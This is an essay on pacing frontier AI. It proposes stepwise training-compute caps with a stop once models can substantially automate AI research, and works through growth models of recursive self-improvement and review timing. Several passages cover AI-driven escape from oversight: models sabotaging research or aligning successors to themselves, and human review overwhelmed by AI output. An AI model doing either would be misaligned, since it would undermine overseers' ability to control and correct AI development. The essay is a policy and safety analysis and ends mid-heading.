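# Automated AI research as a stop condition in stepwise increases of training compute

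## Stepwise compute increases and the case for one special stop

A stepwise compute scheme is a way to restart development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models after a halt. Governments would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, then raise the limit one step at a time, with a safety review before each step. The steps could continue for as long as the reviews go well, or they could end when a model reaches a particular capability. One candidate is skill at AI research, in which case the steps would stop once a model could substantially speed up the development of new models. No such scheme is in force, and the argument for this stopping rule is much older than today's AI companies.

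### Caps, gates and reviews

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call training compute a key determinant of what a model can do. They cite growth of 1.5 billion times in fourteen years for the top models, or roughly four and a half times a year. They also favour regulating compute because inspectors can count it before a dangerous model exists, whereas a model can't be tested until it has been trained.

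Developers also find better algorithms, data and training methods, so the same number of FLOP yields more capability each year. This yield per FLOP is *software efficiency*, and *effective compute* is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to some base year. If methods have become twice as efficient since the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2×10^25. A treaty can cap training compute fairly directly, but effective compute keeps rising under the cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained at their proposed limit would be more capable than models of that size were when they wrote, potentially much more.

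In a hypothetical scheme, a halt ends with an agreement that caps training at 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the training compute that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025. Each approved step multiplies the cap by four, and each review takes six months.

Developers train models at a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP and then reach a *gate*, a decision point at which reviewers must approve a model before the cap rises again. In the *gate review*, reviewers test the model for dangerous capabilities, analyse the results and the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, and decide whether to approve it. If they do, the cap rises to 4×10^25 FLOP. Developers then train at the new cap, and reviewers repeat the process. Two more approvals would raise the cap to 1.6×10^26 and then 6.4×10^26 FLOP, 64 times the original.

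These numbers are for bookkeeping and do not represent a cautious policy. Back-to-back reviews would let the cap rise sixteenfold in a year, far above the historical rate, although training runs also take months, which would slow the increase.

Raising the compute cap in small steps has an advantage over lifting a halt all at once. Chips and ideas accumulate while training is halted, and a rising cap lets developers use some of them under supervision. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative policy options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns of this "dry tinder", since compute that an international agreement has kept away from AI development could feed very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

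Stepwise compute caps don't account for gains in software efficiency. Suppose that methods became four times as efficient during the review in the example. Developers would then have gained the equivalent of an entire step without approval, even though the cap was still 10^25.

### Safeguards, or a stop

Suppose the model trained at 4×10^25 FLOP can talk an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen. That's alarming, but the developer has familiar ways to respond. It can train the model to refuse such requests, add filters, restrict the full version to vetted users, and guard the model's files against theft. If these safeguards pass the reviewers' tests, the cap rises to 1.6×10^26 FLOP. The same process would usually apply to a model that is skilled at breaking into computer networks.

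This is a *conditional threshold*: a capability level that developers may pass once specified safeguards, or arguments for safety, are in place. The promises that AI companies made around the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 take this form. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that the companies were to explain how they would find and apply mitigations for the most severe threats, and that they promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A conditional threshold can therefore stop a developer too, possibly for a long time, but the developer knows that building better safeguards will end the stop.

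A *ceiling* is a limit on capability. Once a model reaches it, no further compute steps are allowed, whatever safeguards the developer has in place. If the model trained at 1.6×10^26 FLOP could substantially speed up AI research, the developer could not take the step to 6.4×10^26, even if the review found no problems with biology or hacking. The cap on compute would stay where it was unless the agreement itself were changed.

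Some people who take automated research seriously would rather not use a measure as blunt as a ceiling. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes an "if-then" rule. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources out of those activities and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Research automation could continue under that rule, but more slowly and with more supervision. Anyone who wants a ceiling instead has to explain why a model that does AI research calls for a stricter response than a model that helps people make pathogens, which sounds worse.

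### Why AI research is a special case

Capabilities differ in how much they help build the next model. Knowing how to grow a pathogen doesn't bring a model any closer to building its successor. However much harm its misuse causes, human researchers still have to build the next model at a human pace, with whatever compute the cap allows, so the gates still control the process.

*AI research automation*, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, differs from a capability such as skill in biology because its product is more AI progress. A model that finds better training methods leads to a better model, which may find better methods still. These gains come from software efficiency, which a cap on training compute doesn't limit. The cap still slows AI progress after a model becomes skilled in biology, but a model skilled in AI research offers a way around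 the cap, which reviewers would have supplied by approving one compute increase too many.

The extreme case is called *recursive self-improvement*. Fortune (2026), reporting on a post by the AI company Anthropic, describes it as AI systems that autonomously design, build and train their successors. Anthropic wrote that nobody had reached that point, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The ceiling on training compute would apply before then. A model can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and approve the runs, and the worry is that once people are no longer needed, it will be too late to start debating caps. How strong the feedback would be is disputed, partly because experiments also need compute, which a cap on training might or might not make scarce. The argument for a ceiling is much weaker if the feedback dies out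 quickly.

The review may also be too slow. The six-month review in the example makes sense only if the model being tested still indicates what developers can build when the six months are up. If AI systems are doing much of the research, the methods may have changed several times by then, and the reviewers' report will describe a model that no longer matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. To illustrate the mismatch, he says that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source on how fast AI is moving, but the point about institutions doesn't depend on his forecast.

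Reviewers also rely on the developer's staff to explain what they built, which gets harder as the staff build less of it themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too clever for an expert to follow. Their evidence includes anecdotes about an Anthropic employee who on bad days has no idea what they have been doing and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They also studied leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human review comments per line fell. Fewer comments don't prove less understanding, but the trend is worrying for a scheme whose safety depends on someone being able to answer the reviewers' questions.

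The concern about review speed applies even without a runaway feedback loop, because a single large jump in the pace of research would make each six-month review go out of date sooner. Biology and hacking capabilities don't have this effect, at least not directly.

### From Good's argument to a red line

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the feedback argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, but he didn't call for preventing it. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

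Good's premise is stronger than the modern argument requires. A model could be very bad at most intellectual activities and still be excellent at improving training methods, which is the ability that matters for a compute cap.

The idea turned into a proposed prohibition in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, convened in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system from being able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to an AI that trains a separate successor. The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the line. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation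 on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm. This response did not commit anyone to adopting the red lines.

This red line is a precursor of the ceiling, but the signatories listed self-improvement alongside help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, power-seeking and deception, and didn't single it out for stricter treatment. Their wording also makes human approval and assistance the test. On a literal reading, a company complies if its staff approve every AI-written experiment, however fast the experiments come. The following year, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* pointed out that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without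 comprehension meaningless. A ceiling avoids that argument because it depends on what the model can do, regardless of who approved the work, but it needs a testable definition of "substantially speed up".

By 2026 Anthropic was arguing for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* identifies recursive self-improvement as the trigger the company had in mind. Fortune reports that Anthropic supports a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions. Later that year more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

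### The nearest published schemes

Several published proposals contain parts of this scheme. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and mandatory approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They explicitly aim to halt progress before anyone builds a general AI that could automate AI research. Their plan shares the motive for the special stop but does not include stepwise increases in compute. The thresholds can be revised, but the restrictions are meant to stay in place, potentially for decades, until superintelligence can be built safely. The plan's stages lead from today's world to the full restrictions, rather than from a halt back to larger training runs.

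Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a procedure for revising a compute cap. An expert panel would meet regularly and use broad capability tests to inform its decisions, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But their main concern is that a fixed cap goes out of date as efficiency improves, so the panel's job is to keep the limit meaningful. They don't describe gates that lead to larger training runs.

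Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training that is both above a certain FLOP threshold and aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic technologies. In one version, companies would need permission for runs above the threshold. The proposal restricts who may go ahead but doesn't set a point at which everyone must stop.

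One option from the AI Futures Project targets research automation directly by letting companies use a model to do or assist AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The project favors this partly because it delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves, a danger separate from the speed of progress. It also notes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may not mind the rule, since they wouldn't expect it to slow much down. A ceiling on further compute would appeal to them less, because it would rule out every later step to prevent an explosion they don't expect.

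The most similar plan is probably the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around a verified deal between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The scenario therefore includes a halt, then resumed progress under rules, then a stop that depends on capability. But that stop comes far later than a ceiling on research automation would, since a model could transform AI research well before it outperformed the best lawyers and historians.

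None of these proposals combines stepwise compute gates with a ceiling on AI research automation. The pacing proposals that Bodkin and colleagues survey, which include capability checkpoints, compute caps on capabilities research and the mandatory lag, do not combine them either. The rule takes its capability threshold from the safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves and its compute limits from treaty proposals. No government or company has put the two together in practice.

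## How automated research could make AI progress self-accelerating

Economists have a fairly simple model of when the feedback from AI research to AI progress would keep building and when it would die out. But its key numbers come from limited data, and its simplest version leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

### Once around the loop

A company with a model that does AI research about as well as its own staff could run many copies of it. When the copies find a way to make software more efficient, the company can use the gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, or to run more copies of the existing one. Either way, its research capacity grows without more staff or chips, and the added capacity goes into finding the next improvements.

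This workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers frontier companies now employ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, which may be optimistic.

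Technologies often contribute to their own development. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software, though this feedback isn't usually called an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the work of building its successor. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

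### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency and E be research effort, the amount of useful research work going on at a given time. The standard model is:

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the additional researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find after the easy ones have been found. If β is 1, the same workforce makes progress half as fast once A has doubled.

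With a fixed human workforce, E stays constant and growth slows as A rises. This is the usual pattern in industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research effort.

Full automation changes this because the workforce now depends on A. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. With suitable units, E equals A, and the equation becomes:

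growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". If r = 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the greater difficulty, and progress stays at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software progress in training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same pace.

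| | λ = 0.70, β = 1 (r = 0.7) | λ = 1, β = 1 (r = 1) | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 123% | 100% | 76% |
| Length of the ninth doubling | 24 months | 4.5 months | 16 days |
| Total time for nine doublings | 9 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. In the fastest case, progress by then is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

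If the fastest case continued forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at this extreme, and that economists have checked it only against growth of a few percent a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time it takes to go once around the loop rapidly approaches zero. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so a 16-day doubling would have to come from something quicker, such as repeated improvements to an already trained model.

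The assumption that E rises in proportion to A works well when the gains let a model run on less compute, since halving the compute per copy allows twice as many copies. When the gains make the model smarter, the assumption requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional exchange and call this potentially questionable. It could undervalue smarter models, because many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of gain, with more efficient models adding AI labour per chip and more capable models reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction is important before full automation, because extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do.

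### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill give the most detailed estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They used historical data from three subfields of AI research and estimated research labour from the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate.

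The estimates are very uncertain, though. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to replace some of the guesswork.

It's also unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low. Counting authors can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed, or include people whose work didn't. Most estimates cover only the main phase of training, and r could be higher if they included later improvements, such as further training on specific skills or better software for using tools. But the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some methods only work well at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind current language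 models, gives large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Attributing all of this progress to research effort would give an estimate that is too high for a world in which compute stops growing.

The bias from growing compute matters most for applying these numbers to a stepwise scheme, because a compute cap is meant to limit that growth.

Other researchers are similarly cautious. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware after full automation. An earlier survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that r could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and mixed. On balance, the published estimates suggest acceleration, but an r below 1 wouldn't be surprising.

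### The compute objection

Automated researchers would still need to run experiments to test their ideas. In AI research, this means training models, often many of them, and adding automated researchers doesn't add chips. If experiments are the limiting factor, millions of automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for results.

A formula that economists often use for combining two inputs shows how much this matters. Let L be AI labour and K be the compute available for experiments:

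E = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, so E also starts at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute, and a negative value means that a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only the compute term remains, so E approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ = −1 and 32 when ρ = −0.2.

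| Increase in AI labour | Research effort at ρ = −1 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

At ρ = −1, a tenfold increase in labour gives nearly all the possible speedup. At ρ = −0.2, compute is still a bottleneck, but a very weak one. Davidson uses this value in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and estimates a maximum speedup in software progress of around 30-fold. In both cases the feedback loop eventually fades, because research effort stops growing while improvements keep getting harder to find.

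Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, and so a much larger workforce could speed it up substantially. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because a lab can badly need the researchers it has and still have little use for more. At ρ = −1, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to less than a fifth, but multiplying labour by ten less than doubles it.

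#### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute people and compute for each other. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period, so they could see how much companies shifted from people to compute. A large shift suggests that the two are good substitutes.

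They measure the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and labour can make up for missing compute. In a version of the analysis that treats all research compute alike, they found σ = 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no upper limit on research effort.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even if each unit of compute gets cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too. The same data therefore support both sides, depending on whether the scarce input is raw compute or the number of near-frontier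 experiments.

Neither answer is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ in the raw-compute version fell to 0.89. That is slightly on the bottleneck side of 1, but too close to 1 to settle the question. They also had to assume, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't distort the results. A ratio that changed over the years could, and Whitfill and Wu say that it could make the version based on near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

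#### Replies to the objection

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips supports more research over time. But this may not hold in Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments. If an improvement makes experiments and frontier training more efficient by the same proportion, and the company spends the gain on a more advanced frontier model, it still has only enough compute for the same number of experiments at that frontier.

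Researchers might instead learn more from small experiments. If they could predict the behaviour of a frontier model from a test one thousandth its size, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests. But a one-time gain of this kind would only delay the bottleneck. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from tests on small ones.

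There is some evidence that this would be difficult. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues agree that past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but say companies may have found such methods because they expected to keep scaling up. A company whose compute was fixed would have a reason to look for different methods, as academic labs already do to some extent.

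A stepwise scheme that capped only training runs could also loosen the bottleneck that sceptics rely on. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of the largest training run. If an agreement froze the size of the largest run while companies kept adding chips for research, they could run more experiments near the frontier than before.

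### How strong the loop was in 2026

r describes a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question about the present: whether AI is already useful enough for progress to speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

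- how much software efficiency eventually improves when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve
- how much AI capabilities improve when software efficiency rises

If any link is weak, the product is small. To estimate the effect of research effort on software efficiency, they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the result is about 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and estimate an elasticity of about 6.5 for the effect of software efficiency on capabilities. For the product to reach 1, the remaining link, from capabilities to research effort, must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher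 has to make research about 15% more productive.

They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; meeting it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Research also depends on compute, so it speeds up by less than the engineers do.

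On this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. However, the 15% threshold is sensitive to its assumption that software efficiency triples each year, a 2024 figure that covers only the main phase of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A note by two of the paper's researchers, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft.

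It is easier to defend the claim that the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research is strengthening than any claim about the point at which it becomes self-sustaining. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them, so a given gain in capability probably helps research more than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be strengthening and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

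They also describe ways acceleration could start and then stall, which they call *growth spurts*. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, then even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some components also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. METR saw something like this when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce gains.

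Progress could also accelerate only in narrow capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving much more slowly at tasks where feedback is scarce. A ceiling on research automation would still apply.

Chan and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, are more alarmed. They consider whether diminishing returns, compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks or slow processes such as long training runs would prevent an intelligence explosion, which they define as the compression of years of progress into months or less, and find that none clearly rules it out. They agree that productivity gains haven't reached the necessary threshold but say that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their assessment is less independent than it appears, because they cite Cunningham and colleagues for the threshold and take their figures for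 r from Ho and Whitfill. They also add a judgement about the stakes, which senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic notably signed. They call on governments to require reporting on research automation and to develop ways of pacing it, which could include limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, but they don't propose a ceiling.

### What a fading loop means for a ceiling

The growth model suggests that a feedback loop could still do harm even if it eventually slows, though sceptics sometimes argue as though it would be harmless. One extreme example is the compute-limited case with ρ = −0.2, λ and β set to 1, and AI labour that becomes unlimited overnight. Progress starts at 32 times today's pace and slows steadily back to today's pace. By then software is 32 times as efficient, a gain that takes about six months instead of the nearly two years it would take at today's pace.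 In the example scheme, where each approved step multiplies the compute cap by four, this gain is equivalent to two and a half steps taken without a reviewer's approval.

A tighter bottleneck makes the burst much smaller. At ρ = −1, progress starts at twice today's pace and slows to normal once software efficiency has doubled. That doubling takes about three months, instead of the four and a half it would take at today's pace. In that case, a ceiling would prevent only a fairly small speedup.

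Diminishing returns alone don't rule out a burst of rapid progress either. Suppose r is 0.7, as in the first column of the earlier table, but full automation immediately multiplies research effort by ten. Leaving aside compute limits, the pace of progress jumps fivefold and then declines. Before the pace falls back to its original level, software efficiency rises more than 200-fold in about a year and a half, half the time it would take at today's pace. The table showed a much slower loop at the same r because it left out the initial jump.

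Partial automation can greatly speed up research before r applies. If AI did three quarters of the work in each research project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, projects would finish about four times as fast. A ceiling that took effect only once r was shown to exceed 1 would therefore come too late to prevent much of the acceleration. It would have to take effect when AI speeds up research, or becomes able to.

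How much acceleration a ceiling on training compute would prevent depends largely on how much compute limits research progress, and AI companies hold the most useful evidence on this. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found almost no public data on the last of these.

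## How faster progress shortens the time for gate review

A cap on training compute does not stop software efficiency from improving, and the gains could match the effect of a full compute step before the example's six-month review ends. A formula gives the time this would take.

### How long software takes to cover one step

Let s be the factor by which software efficiency grows in a year at the normal pace. The *acceleration factor*, a, is the pace of AI progress divided by the pace expected without AI contributions to research. With training compute fixed, the calculation treats all progress as software progress, so after t years software efficiency has grown by a factor of s^(a·t). Software has covered a compute step of size k when

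s^(a·t) = k

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = ln k / (a · ln s)

Suppose each step multiplies training compute by four and software efficiency triples each year, so *k* = 4 and *s* = 3. At the normal pace, *t* is 1.39/1.10 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. Doubling *a* halves the time.

| Acceleration factor | Time for software to cover a fourfold step | Software gain during a six-month review |
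|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 months | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 3 | 5 months | 5.2-fold |
| 5 | 3 months | 15.6-fold |

Software progress overtakes the six-month review once the acceleration factor a reaches about 2.5. AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at twofold and fivefold acceleration, and Davidson has proposed threefold, so the break-even point is among the levels that people already treat as alarming.

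These figures are illustrative, and a would not stay constant in practice. If the feedback loop were strengthening, a would rise during the review, and the reviewers would have less time than the table shows.

The calculation also assumes that developers keep using the new model for research while reviewers examine it. An agreement could forbid that, and then only older models would contribute to a. Companies don't currently work that way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it already uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than its predecessors, and the model can keep doing research throughout that period.

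The break-even point is also where faster software progress makes up for the growth lost to a cap on training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software efficiency also triples each year, effective compute rises 15-fold, enough for a fourfold step every six months. A cap removes the fivefold growth, so each fourfold step takes 15 months. But at an acceleration factor of 2.5, software alone improves nearly 16-fold a year, and developers under the cap would move as fast as the frontier does today without one.

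Allowing software progress equal to a whole unapproved step during a review is also a lenient standard. Reviewers might want to limit that progress to half a step, a twofold gain in software efficiency. An acceleration factor of about 1.3 is then enough to reach the limit within a six-month review.

The example's numbers have a real precedent. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 revision of its policy, quotes the original rule, which required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. The revision kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six. Because the trigger counted effective compute, better software could make new tests necessary even if training runs stayed the same size. A treaty could use the same kind of trigger, but inspectors would need to know how much software efficiency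 had improved, which researchers disagree about even in hindsight.

### Estimates of software progress

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and only the main phase of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gets about three by removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling price of open models, but it measures the cost of running a model, not training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess of about four, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

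Later work suggests faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then uses three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the software stays the same. It attributes to software any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

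At s = 6, software progress matches a fourfold increase in training compute in about nine months at the normal pace. If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.55, this takes six months, as long as a six-month review. The sixfold figure is uncertain. The first two Llama families imply a four- or fivefold improvement per year, and the third implies a 20-fold improvement, which the researchers themselves find suspicious. Across all three, the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

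In the same data, frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale. Ho and Denain's team estimate that software would still add about 0.3 a year if compute stopped growing, so a cap on compute would slow progress by a little under half. Even without any acceleration, the best models would gain about 0.15 units during a six-month review, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

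In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He also led the two earlier studies, so the rise in the estimates from three to six to ten is partly one researcher revising his own estimate as the data improve.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Epoch AI notes that the method gives 30,000-fold for one of the levels, which is not credible.

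Even a correct catch-up rate would probably be too high for s, because some catch-up comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't let them reach new ones at 10^25. If governments set the cap below the training compute of existing models, however, developers could distil those models into new ones that fit under the cap, unless the agreement blocked access to the older models.

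Catch-up matters more for enforcement. If training efficiency normally triples each year (s = 3) and automated research makes progress five times faster, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model six months later with about 6×10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to monitor many more computers to detect this, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that monitoring either start broad or expand over time.

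### Whether a cap would slow software too

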